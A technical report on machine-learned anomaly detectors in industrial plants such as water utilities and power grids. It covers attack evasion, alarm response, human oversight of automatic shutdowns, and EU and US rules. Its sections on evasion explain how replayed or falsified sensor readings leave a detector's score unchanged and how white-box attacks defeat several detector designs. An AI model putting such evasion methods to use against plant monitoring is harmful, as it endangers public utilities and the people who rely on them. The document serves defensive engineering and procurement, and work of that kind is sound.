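Some experiments also give the attacker unusual advantages. Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of the plant is a significant requirement. They cite an earlier study in which the attacker had to send the same readings to the PLC and the detector, so false readings had to deceive the detector and still make the PLC do something harmful. That study found no effective evasion, even though the attacker knew the detector and the plant's future states.

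The argument is weaker for attacks that take time, such as slow overdosing or repeated strain on a pump, because the damage grows while the attack stays hidden. An attacker who falsifies the data that feeds the operators' screens may also deceive a detector without knowing it exists.

All the evasions of learned detectors described so far were experiments. Erba gives Stuxnet as a real example of the same kind of deception. Stuxnet changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and replayed recorded readings so that monitoring systems showed normal operation. It shows that a capable attacker may go to the trouble of falsifying readings, although it did not attack a learned detector. Known incidents would be a poor guide to how often attackers deceive learned detectors, because few utilities run them and a successful evasion leaves no alarm to investigate.

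A small utility should therefore secure its accounts and remote connections before defending against evasion. Evasion is a greater risk at a plant that does fewer manual checks when its detector raises no alarms.

### Why a consistent false account can't be detected from the inside

A detector calculates its score from the readings it receives. Suppose an attacker replaces every reading with a recording of last Tuesday, when the plant ran normally and the detector stayed quiet. If the detector uses nothing else, it does the same calculation on the same numbers and gets the same score:

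score(false readings) = score(last Tuesday's readings) < threshold.

If an attacker replays normal readings recorded last Tuesday, the detector will raise an alarm only if it raised a false alarm on the same readings then. A larger network, more training data or a second detector that sees only those readings can't change this. Similarly, false readings that agree with a power grid's equations pass the residual test, because it checks only whether readings fit those equations.

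The experiments with a full replay come close to this limit. Recall fell to zero on BATADAL and to 0.07 on WADI. Recall on WADI may have stayed above zero partly because the switch from live to old readings can itself look like a sudden change.

The detector needs information that the attacker hasn't falsified. A check against the calendar or the weather could reveal that demand recorded on a Tuesday is being replayed on a Sunday. A search for exact repeats would also catch a copied recording, but not newly fabricated readings that look normal.

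Staff can also make a small, harmless change to the plant at an unpredictable time and see whether the readings respond. Recorded readings won't respond, though an attacker with a good model of the plant could imitate the response. Erba and colleagues assumed that the control system didn't probe the plant this way, so their results don't show how well probing would work.

### Training on altered examples

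Developers sometimes train a supervised detector on deliberately altered attack readings so that it learns to recognise evasion. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues tried this on SWaT in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). They added 112,480 altered examples to 410,400 normal readings and reported an accuracy of 95%.

The counts behind that figure are less impressive. The best model caught 34,060 of the 53,900 attack readings in the test data, or 63%, and raised no false alarms. A decision tree caught 59% in its best run and only 46 attack readings in its worst. A random forest labelled everything normal and was still 88% accurate, because 88% of the readings were normal. The paper's near-perfect recall is the share of normal readings that the models recognised as normal.

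Mustafa and colleagues made the altered examples from the same file of attacks that they used for testing, so the models had trained on examples closely resembling the test attacks. The published scores also come from ordinary SWaT attacks, not from new attempts to evade the trained models. The study is therefore weak evidence that this training protects a detector in service.

The power-grid experiment by Hoque and colleagues is a better guide. In that experiment, this kind of training still left almost half the false data undetected. Erba and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit detectors trained only on normal data, because that data contains no examples of attacks to alter.

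### Process invariants and sensors on a separate path

Invariants make evasion harder by forcing the attacker to falsify more readings. The earlier tank gains one cubic metre an hour because two flow in and one flows out. An attacker who reports a steady level must also change a flow reading, for example by reporting an outflow of two. If the water goes to a second tank, that tank should then receive an extra cubic metre an hour, so the attacker must change its readings too. The attacker must keep falsifying readings in this way to the edge of the plant, and any meter along the way that the attacker can't alter will contradict the false ones.

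Invariants that engineers derive from a plant's design can also be hard to trigger falsely. In the SWaT study that Moradpoor and colleagues summarise, nine such invariants raised no false alarms under attack, but they failed to detect the attacks. Invariants limit what an attacker can falsify unnoticed only if they cover the right equipment.

A sensor on a separate path can provide readings that the attacker can't alter. An example is a second level gauge connected by its own cable to a separate alarm. Suppose this alarm would go off in 60% of shifts with an attack and 0.1% of those without, independently of the main detector. If an attacker has cut the main detector's recall to 10%, a shift with no alarm from either system lowers the chance that an attack took place during it from 1% to 0.36%. With the main detector alone, the chance would fall only to 0.9%.

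The experiments support the idea, though none tested this arrangement in a working plant. Full replay on BATADAL reduced recall to zero, but leaving three of the 43 sensors out of the attacker's reach raised it to 0.25. Chebolu and colleagues also studied a model that predicts crop yields from five data sources. Six of the 31 possible groups of sources let an attacker change the prediction undetected. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced this to two, and a further check on the planted area removed the last two.

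The extra sensor has to measure something that the attack changes. A second level gauge, for example, won't reveal a false chlorine reading. The extra sensor's signal also has to reach the alarm by a separate path, because an intruder who controls a PLC can falsify the readings from both gauges if they are connected to it.

### Several unlike detectors

Two detectors can compensate for each other's weaknesses, as the autoencoder and the convolutional network did in the poisoning experiments. Erba combined detectors and reports that the combination withstood all the simple deceptions he tested.

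Different neural networks may still be similar enough for the same attack to work against all of them. Erba and colleagues created false BATADAL readings without knowing which detector would receive them, then tried them on three designs. When the attacker controlled every sensor, recall fell from 0.60 to 0.14 for the autoencoder, from 0.63 to 0.12 for a recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one. A plant would probably gain more from combining a neural network with invariants than with another neural network.

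An attacker who knows every detector in the combination is harder to stop. Erba and Tippenhauer found in *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* that such an attacker could completely evade a wide range of detectors built on different techniques. Keeping the models secret gives some protection, but Chebolu and colleagues found that attackers who trained their own imitations of the models could still do between about a third and all of the typical harm.

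A second detector also adds false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.5% of normal minutes, and never the same minutes, staff get about 14 flagged minutes a day instead of seven.

### Protecting the data and the detector

Authentication lets a receiver check that a reading came from the right device and that nobody changed it on the way. Erba and colleagues expect that authenticating every sensor signal would stop attacks on readings in transit but have drawbacks for normal operation. Many devices in the field are decades old and don't support authentication or encryption.

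Newer equipment doesn't always solve this. Erba examined vendors' versions of OPC UA, the data standard Benteler uses for its presses, and concluded that they often can't be deployed securely. A plant that can't authenticate everything could start with the readings that would hide the most harm if an attacker falsified them.

Authentication proves where a reading came from, but the reading may still be false. If a PLC signs the data, an intruder who controls the PLC can sign false values. If the sensor signs it, someone can still heat a temperature probe or block a pipe. An attacker who breaks into the historian or the detector's computer can change the data after the check. The detector should therefore verify signatures itself, and its computer needs at least as much protection as the equipment the detector monitors.

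Staff also need to know that the detector is still running. An intruder who can switch it off, raise its threshold or block its messages does not need to falsify readings. A separate system can raise an alarm when the detector stops sending regular status messages, and staff can compare the detector's model and settings with a stored copy.

In a stronger test, an engineer creates a safe, known disturbance at the sensor, for example by lifting a float switch, and checks that the alarm reaches the control room. This would expose a disabled detector, a frozen signal or a replayed recording. Tests should run at unpredictable times, so that an attacker can't restore the true readings just for the test.

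## Responding to an alarm

Operators can check the equipment before acting on an unexplained alert if the plant gives them a written procedure and enough time to follow it. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes only two choices, ignoring the alert or ordering a costly shutdown without knowing whether it is needed.

### From alarm to decision

Staff should agree in advance who has authority to stop which equipment. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that delays in real incidents and exercises often happen because people are unsure who leads the response and who has authority to isolate control systems.

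1. Check the alarm against a reading that doesn't travel over the same network. A second screen isn't enough, because attackers in the 2026 intrusions chose the numbers that operators saw, as Help Net Security points out. A gauge on the tank, a portable meter or a person at the pump is better. When researchers raised SWaT's reported tank level to 1,100 mm, anyone who measured the tank directly would have found less water.

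2. Decide whether the cause is a change of operation, a fault or an attack, using the table below.

3. Choose an action according to the harm that could occur before the cause is clear. In the earlier example of a filling tank, the worker has to leave within 16 minutes, even if nobody knows the cause. Staff who suspect an attack should save the PLC's program and logs before they reset anything.

4. Record the time, the evidence, the decision and what staff eventually found.

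5. Have a second person review the label before it enters the training data.

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Change of operation | A work order, a restart, a new setting that someone confirms having made | Note the change and keep watching |
| Fault | The local gauge contradicts one sensor, or the equipment is hot, noisy or leaking, and the logs look normal | Switch to standby equipment and call maintenance |
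| Attack | Several readings contradict local gauges, or the logs contain an unknown connection or program change | Block remote access, control the equipment locally and call the incident lead |
| Unclear | The evidence is missing or contradictory | Treat it as an attack if waiting could cause serious harm |

A phone call can often explain an alarm. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed security analysts for *99% False Positives*, and one described investigating a surge of unusual network traffic. The traffic came from a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling the analysts.

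The record should include the evidence as well as the verdict. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's computers for intrusions. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification for their decisions.

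If a plant's staff did equally well, 17 of every 100 labels would be wrong. Some of those errors could put attack readings into the normal training data, and some detectors can be badly weakened when even 1% of that data comes from attacks. Staff should therefore keep readings from unresolved alarms out of the training data.

### Finding the sensor behind an alarm

Some detectors list the devices most likely to have caused an alarm, which is known as attribution. The simplest method ranks devices by the size of their residuals. Another replaces one device's readings with normal values and recalculates the anomaly score:

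contribution = original score − average score after the replacement.

Suppose the anomaly score is 10. The score drops to 3 when the software replaces the tank level reading, and to 8 when the software replaces the flow reading. The level contributes 7 and the flow 2, so the operator should check the level sensor first.

A replacement value may itself raise the score if it creates an impossible combination, such as a running pump with a flow reading taken when the pump was off. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, take replacements from past periods when the other devices had similar readings. They report that this identifies causes more accurately on SWaT.

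Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested how often attributions are right. They used 156 manipulations of single devices, 67 from SWaT and WADI and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. They ranked the devices by error at the moment of the first alarm, and the table shows how often the manipulated device ranked near the top.

| Detector | First place | Top five | Top ten |
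|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast for each device | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD, which compares each device with its own past pattern | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM (another recurrent network) | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Even with the best detector, an operator who checked only the first device on the list would check the wrong one in more than 60% of attacks. An earlier paper by Kravchik and Shabtai reported success on eight of ten SWaT attacks, but it didn't evaluate the others.

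Many of the errors came from the timing of the alarm. The three neural networks used the last 50 readings, most of which were still normal if the alarm came soon after an attack began. If it came much later, other equipment had already reacted and looked abnormal too. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began, by which time many other readings had drifted from their expected values.

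Attributions were usually best when the alarm came 50 to 99 readings after the attack began, but only 31 of the three networks' 302 detections came in that window. Fung and colleagues then recalculated the attributions from the first 50 readings of each attack. With the convolutional network, a method called LEMNA had ranked the manipulated device 25% of the way down the list on average, and the new timing improved this to 11%. For SWaT's 51 devices, that is a move from about 13th place to 6th.

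Operators don't know when an attack began, but an investigator can try several likely start times in the historian's records. This can also help with attacks that the detector missed, since LEMNA's rankings were about as accurate for those as for the attacks it caught. On/off devices such as valves remained difficult, ranking on average 25% to 29% of the way down the list, compared with 8% to 9% for sensors. A weighted combination of three methods did better than any one of them, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. A control-room screen could therefore show a provisional list at once and update it half a minute later.

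Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners to rate the usefulness of such lists from 1 to 5. A list of ten devices scored 4.3 if it left out the manipulated device in 5% of attacks, 2.9 at 20% and 1.6 at 40%. The combined method's error rate on SWaT was close to 20%. At that level of performance, a list of 20 devices with a 10% error rate scored slightly higher, at 3.1.

Newer tests have produced better results, with caveats. In *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025), the predicted causes included an attacked part of SWaT in 8 of 11 cases. But the researchers chose attacks with a defined impact and predictable outcome, and identifying a part of the plant is easier than identifying one sensor.

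*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) claims to rank the main cause first in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for the best alternative. It also claims to have successfully analysed all 41 SWaT attacks, although five of the attacks on iTrust's list left no physical trace. A buyer should wait for an independent test before relying on the 78.4% figure.

Staff still have to work out how one event led to another. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) links related SWaT devices in a graph, but the links have no direction, so interpreting them depends on the order of events and knowledge of the control logic. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) uses a language model to suggest possible causes and checks for the operator, but it assesses the explanations only qualitatively. The checks are more useful than the suggested causes because carrying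 them out will show whether the explanation is right.

### What repeated false alarms do to staff

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false alarms and two disagreed. One interviewee said that 99% of alarms were false.

The interviews showed that many of these alarms were what one analyst called benign triggers: the tool had correctly found what it was looking for, but the activity was legitimate. For example, a tool may repeatedly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. In a plant, an unscheduled backwash could also cause a benign trigger. It is useful for staff to label benign triggers separately from real errors because the two may need different fixes. A better detector may reduce real errors, while a link to the maintenance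 schedule may be enough to prevent benign triggers.

Analysts also had little respect for tools that raised alarms without explanation. However, these analysts worked mostly with office networks, only two survey respondents used machine learning tools, and five of the seven centres were in the UK. Plant operators may judge alarms differently because they can often compare an alarm with a physical gauge.

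There can be far more alarms than people can read. Yang (2024) describes a US supercomputing centre that recorded 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022, but only 227 true incidents from 2002 to 2022. If incidents came at a steady rate, there were at least two million alerts for each incident.

People may stop responding to real alarms as well as false ones. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, whose new detection tool found the malware. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

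The crew of a drilling rig switched off its entire alarm system before a fatal gas-well blowout. The lack of alarms contributed to workers not knowing that gas was entering the well. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) thinks the crew probably did this because of excessive nuisance alarms, though *CSB's Status Change Summary* says the drillers' reason is unknown. Another CSB document suggests that alarm settings meant for drilling may have seemed irrelevant during other operations. Staff could likewise be tempted to switch off a learned detector that doesn't take account of the plant's operating mode.

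### How many alarms an operator can handle

Process-industry standards set limits on alarm rates. *IChemE Safety Centre's Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects figures from three of them:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
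| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs that long, on average, to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the standards' long-term maximum as 12 alarms an hour, which matches the limit of two in ten minutes.

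These limits cover all alarms on the console, so a learned detector can use only a small part of the allowance. On SWaT, the support vector machine alone would raise nearly 700 false alarms a day, or 29 an hour. Its alarms could also take longer than ten minutes to resolve. If each required an hour's trip to a pumping station, one worker doing nothing else could check only 12 in a 12-hour shift.

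During a plant upset, many readings may become unusual at once. The detector should then raise one alarm that lists the affected devices, instead of adding 20 alarms to the many that operators are already receiving. IChemE's figures are for large plants with a central control room, and it advises smaller plants to adjust them. The figures are also partly based on the 2013 edition of a guide that EEMUA (2024), an industry association, has since updated.

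### Relying on a quiet detector

Over-reliance on a detector causes harm when the detector raises no alarm. Suppose inspection rounds at a plant would catch half of all attacks, and the plant then installs a detector like the SWaT neural network that caught 13 of 36 attacks, or 36%. If the two miss attacks independently, together they catch 68%. But if staff stop their rounds because the detector raises no alarms, only 36% of attacks are caught, fewer than before the plant had a detector.

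Finding that most alarms are genuine can encourage this mistake. A detector can still miss unfamiliar attacks, as happened in the tests by Kus and colleagues.

The detector may also have no data from the equipment under attack. A 2025 SANS report found that only about one in eight organisations could see every stage of an attack on industrial systems, with monitoring weakest at the controllers and field devices. The control-room screen should therefore list the equipment the detector covers and the date of its last successful test. Staff should keep making their rounds unless the plant has evidence from tests on similar attacks that the detector can replace those rounds.

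### Who stops the pump?

A plant can let a detector advise, prepare an action for someone to approve, or act by itself. Suppose a pump would cost $60,000 to replace and each unnecessary shutdown costs $2,000. As in the earlier testing example, the detector raises 219 false alarms and one true alarm a year. The figures in the table are invented.

| Level | Cost of false alarms in a year | Cost of delay |
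|---|---|---|
| Advice only: someone checks the pump, then stops it by hand | 73 hours of work, at 20 minutes each | The pump is lost if damage takes less than 20 minutes |
| Action after approval: the operator checks the screen and confirms the shutdown | About 7 hours of work, plus $44,000 if the operator wrongly approves one shutdown in ten | The pump is lost if damage takes less than the two minutes needed for approval, or if nobody is at the screen |
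| Automatic action: the detector stops the pump | $438,000 for 219 shutdowns | Almost none |

Automatic shutdown would cost far more here than the pump it saves. With a $60,000 pump and a cost of $2,000 per unnecessary shutdown, it breaks even at 30 false alarms for each true one. If an unnecessary shutdown cost $20,000, the limit would be three. This comparison assumes that staff would respond too late to save the pump. If they could save it, automatic shutdown would bring less benefit.

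Requiring an operator to approve each shutdown is a reasonable compromise when there are a few minutes to spare. However, an operator with only two minutes can rarely get an independent reading, and may fall into the habit of approving everything. The screen should show the evidence beside the approval button, and the plant should track how many approved shutdowns were unnecessary.

Automatic action is most justified when damage takes seconds or nobody is on site. A pump that runs dry may fail before anyone reads the alarm. A simple low-flow switch can shut the pump down automatically. It is easier to test than a learned detector and can work independently of the plant's network. After the gas-well blowout, CSB asked the oil industry's standards body to promote automatic systems that bring a well to a safe state, according to the petroleum magazine JPT.

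Operators also have good reasons to keep a learned detector from acting alone. Stopping a pump can cut a town's water pressure, and an attacker could provoke false alarms to cause a shutdown. Staff may also disable a system they don't trust. Target's security staff had switched off their tool's ability to delete malware automatically, and Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business.

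A plant that still wants automatic action could start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a new remote connection. For a pump, the plant could require a second, independent sign of danger before an automatic shutdown, and return control to the operator after one such shutdown per shift.

### Working without the detector

Staff need to know when to stop relying on the detector. Good reasons include:

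- it has lost data from important sensors, or the clocks no longer agree;
- its model or settings differ from the stored copy;
- it failed to raise an alarm during a planned test;
- the plant has changed equipment or entered an operating mode missing from the training data;
- false alarms have exceeded what staff can check for two weeks in a row.

In most of these cases, an engineer can take the alarms off the operators' screens but leave the detector recording. The records may help explain what went wrong, especially after tampering. The engineer should tell every shift, write down the reason and set a date for review.

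Temporarily silencing a single troublesome alarm is better than disabling the whole system. IChemE describes "shelving", in which the operator hides an alarm until a control such as a time limit brings it back. The drilling rig's system let the crew silence individual alarms or adjust their limits, but they turned everything off. A plant can prevent this by requiring a supervisor's approval to disable the whole system.

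While the detector is out of use, checks against fixed limits and process invariants should keep running on equipment that doesn't depend on it. Staff can make more frequent rounds, read local gauges and compare tank levels with metered flows. They may also have to operate pumps and valves by hand, as many utilities did after the July 2026 attacks. This requires printed instructions, current contact numbers and enough people for every shift.

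These skills need practice. JPT reports that the drilling contractor in the blowout did not regularly test whether its drillers would quickly identify signs of trouble. A plant could run a short exercise each month and a longer one twice a year, in which a shift works without the detector and controls one non-critical pump by hand. A supervisor should be ready to stop the exercise if a real problem develops.

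Some drills should begin with an unannounced test alarm. The supervisor times how long staff take to find an independent reading, reach the person with authority and make the equipment safe. If the tank in the earlier example would overflow after 36 minutes and the drill takes 45, the plant needs a faster route to the valve, an earlier alarm or an automatic high-level switch.

Drills also give operators experience with alarms that need a response, which they may otherwise not see for years. A trial before a detector goes into service can give them similar practice. A 2025 study by Fung and colleagues recommends interactive pilot projects that show practitioners how a model works. The pilot should include attacks that the detector misses, so that operators learn when to rely on their own checks.

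## Rules, guidance and the evidence to ask for

The main rules in the EU and North America set no minimum recall for a learned detector and no limit on its false alarms, and some of these rules don't apply to detectors. A buyer or inspector therefore has to judge most of the evidence without an official pass mark. *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that AI is spreading through US infrastructure faster than safeguards against its risks.

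### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with partners including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance lists anomaly detection among the uses of AI in programmable logic controllers, so it covers learned detectors. Operators can also apply it to traditional statistical models.

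The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to check its output.
2. Consider whether AI suits the plant, what data it needs and what part the vendor will play.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and audits.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies advise operators to find out when a system gives wrong results and how its false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, but they don't suggest an acceptable ratio. In their example, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It sets numerical targets for downtime and maintenance costs but requires only that false alarms be "rare". If the generator failed once every two years and the system gave one false warning a month, staff would get 24 false warnings for each failure. The company would need to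 decide in advance whether that counts as rare.

The agencies prefer the plant to push data to the AI system instead of giving the system standing access to the plant. An intruder who breaks into the AI system then has no open route to the PLCs. This design doesn't protect the readings from an intruder already inside the plant. The agencies also warn that a central store of operational data could help an attacker plan more precise damage.

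Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and keep conventional automation or manual control available. For an advisory detector, this means keeping fixed limits and inspection rounds. The agencies recommend exploring tools that explain a model's output, but say it is an open question whether these would be adequate for OT. The attribution tests in the previous section support their caution.

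The agencies recommend continuously refining models with new plant data, but someone should review the data first, as with any retraining. They also suggest that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed limits to anomaly detection as an operator gains experience. Even then, a plant should keep its independent fixed alarms.

The guidance is voluntary. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed to it, along with Australian infrastructure organisations. Several of these companies sell security monitoring, so they benefit if operators buy more of it. Even so, the agencies tell operators to first consider whether an established technology would meet their needs. In its summary, NSA (2025) recommends AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

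An operator can make parts of the guidance binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. The agencies suggest asking for:

- details of every AI feature and a list of the software components;
- the location of the model and of any plant data the vendor keeps;
- notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice;
- the ability to run on site without a continuous internet connection;
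- control over when to switch AI features off.

### NIST's planned profile

The US standards agency NIST is preparing a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will adapt its general framework for managing AI risks to that setting. On 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note for the profile.

The profile should cover anomaly detectors, because one of the note's examples is a plant-monitoring system hardened against adversarial input and monitored for changes "outside verified regions of validity". For a water utility, this could mean testing the detector against evasion and noticing when a drought creates conditions that the detector's test data didn't cover. According to the note, the profile will also address old equipment, rigorous testing and fail-safe operation, but the note contains no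 tests or figures that a buyer could use yet.

NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, was last updated on 30 September 2026 and still lists the concept note. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST is also revising the parent framework.

Another draft, NIST's (2026) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, may be useful sooner. NIST released it in November and invited comments until 18 December. It concentrates on AI agents, but it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. A buyer can ask a supplier to describe every evasion or poisoning test in those terms.

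### When the EU AI Act covers a detector

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Farms, factories and homes aren't on this list, but a detector used in one could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

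Recital 55, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, describes a safety component as one that directly protects people or infrastructure but isn't necessary for the infrastructure to function. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a detector that uses only network traffic to find intruders would normally fall outside the high-risk category. A detector that uses process readings to find both attacks and dangerous faults may not be excluded, because cybersecurity isn't its only purpose.

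The table gives several examples that resemble anomaly detectors, taken from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, dated 19 May 2026.

| Use of the AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
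| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Independent safety systems keep working without it |
| Warning grid operators of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and operators decide what to do |
| Finding intruders in a grid's network traffic | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |

Detectors that support decisions on critical grid functions, such as stability or shutdown procedures, are a harder case. The Commission lists them separately from detectors whose findings an operator merely checks. A supplier shouldn't assume that a person in the control room is enough to keep a decision-support detector out of the high-risk category.

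SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft, a system can be a safety component either because of its intended purpose or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The second test matters for a utility that relies on a lack of alarms. The Commission reasons that a false outage warning doesn't itself cause an outage, and that the grid has other safeguards. But if a utility cuts its inspections because it has a detector, a missed attack becomes more dangerous and the argument about other safeguards becomes weaker.

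For a high-risk detector, the Act requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 15 also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate, but sets no minimum share of attacks that the detector must catch.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. The Act will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear whether the delay also covers public authorities, which matters because many water utilities are publicly owned. A buyer should ask whether the supplier would treat retraining or a change of model as a significant design change.

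The draft guidelines could change too. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July. No final version appears to have followed, and even a final version wouldn't be binding. The European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Monitoring inside North American grid networks

In June 2025, the US energy regulator FERC approved CIP-015-1, a reliability standard for the high-voltage grid. It requires operators of the more important control systems to collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it. The original timetable gives control centres until October 2028 to comply and other covered sites until October 2030.

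The standard therefore covers what a network anomaly detector does, but operators can comply without machine learning. It doesn't cover a detector that monitors only process readings or state estimates. It also sets no minimum recall or maximum false alarm rate, so compliance is weak evidence that a detector works. A product that reads only message headers might satisfy the standard and still miss most changed values, as in the substation tests by Hoque and colleagues.

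CIP-010, a related standard, requires utilities to record a baseline configuration for important systems and manage changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change its output without altering that baseline. The utility's staff may then keep relying on test results from the old model.

### Medical devices and incident reports

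US medical-device law sets security requirements for detectors built into connected medical devices, but not normally for separate detectors that hospitals buy to monitor their networks. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies that seek approval for a connected device to plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide security updates and list the software components. If a manufacturer builds a check for false glucose readings into a connected insulin pump, these requirements apply to the check as part of the device.

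In the EU, an AI safety component of a medical device is classed as high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment. The duties for such products begin on 2 August 2028. A hospital that buys a detector before then will itself need to ask for the evidence.

US rules on reporting incidents concern attacks more than the software that detects them. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 but left CISA to write the rule. CISA's 2024 proposal would require covered operators to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. The duty starts only when a final rule takes effect. CISA had postponed that rule to May 2026, so operators should check its current status with the agency. Grid operators already have reporting duties under the CIP-008 standard.

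Under the proposal, an unconfirmed alarm wouldn't start the 72 hours, and a utility wouldn't have to report that a detector had missed a worn pump. The time when staff confirmed an attack would matter, which is another reason to record how they investigated each alarm. NIST is considering guidance on AI malfunctions as well as cyber incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, but guidance wouldn't require anyone to report.

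### Seven claims and the evidence for them

A buyer or inspector can ask for one kind of evidence for each claim that a supplier or plant makes.

1. "The detector has learned normal operation at this plant." Ask where each training file came from, which operating modes it covers, and what staff removed. Records from another plant don't support this claim.

2. "It finds attacks in time." Ask for results attack by attack, from records made after the training period.

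3. "Staff can handle the alarms." Ask for the weekly numbers of false and true alarms at each site during a silent run.

4. "A few bad records won't ruin it." Ask for the results after someone mixes a known share of attack readings, such as 1%, into the training data.

5. "An intruder can't easily hide an attack from it." Ask the supplier to repeat the attacks with false, frozen and replayed readings, and to state what the attacker knew and controlled. Results for random sensor errors don't count.

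6. "The plant can operate without it." Ask for the date of the last drill without the detector and the time staff took to make the equipment safe.

7. "Staff will stop relying on it when it no longer works." Ask for written conditions for withdrawal and the name of the person who can order it. The contract must let the operator switch the detector off.

Each result should come with the names of the people who ran the test and the exact version of the detector. An inspector can compare the hash of the tested model with that of the installed one. If the hashes differ, the plant needs to repeat any tests whose results the change could affect.

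### A water utility that wants fewer inspections

A hypothetical utility has six remote pumping stations, each with a tank, and staff visit every station once a day. A supplier offers a detector that reads levels, flows and pump states, and claims that weekly visits would then be enough because an intruder couldn't hide an attack. The utility can handle two false alarms a week across all six stations.

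| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned normal operation | 14 months of the utility's own records, with a log of everything staff removed, but no drought | Holds outside a drought |
| It finds attacks in time | It found 18 of 24 attacks that engineers added to later records | Holds for about three attacks in four |
| Staff can handle the alarms | 15 false alarms in a 12-week silent run, with four in the worst week, and three real faults | Holds on average, at 1.25 a week |
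| A few bad records won't ruin it | It found 17 of the 24 attacks after engineers added 1% attack readings to the training data | Holds at that level |
| An intruder can't easily hide an attack | It found 5 of the 24 attacks when engineers also falsified the readings from the affected station's PLC | Fails |
| The utility can operate without it | Staff made a tank safe in 28 minutes during a drill, and it would have overflowed after 36 | Holds for that tank |
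| Staff will stop relying on it when necessary | Written conditions, a named manager and a contract that allows the utility to switch it off | Holds on paper until staff have used it |

The failed test involved only 24 attacks, so luck could have affected the result. Even so, the detector's true detection rate for similar attacks is unlikely to exceed 39% (at 95% confidence), which is far too low to support the supplier's claim.

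The utility can also estimate how much longer attacks would go unnoticed if staff visited less often. Suppose attacks start at random times, a visit always reveals an attack, and the detector raises any alarm immediately. Without the detector, staff would find an attack after an average of 12 hours with daily visits and 84 hours with weekly visits. The detector reduces these averages in proportion to the share of attacks it catches.

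| | Daily visits | Weekly visits |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 12 hours | 84 hours |
| Detector with true readings | 3 hours | 21 hours |
| Detector with false readings from the station's PLC | 9.5 hours | 66.5 hours |

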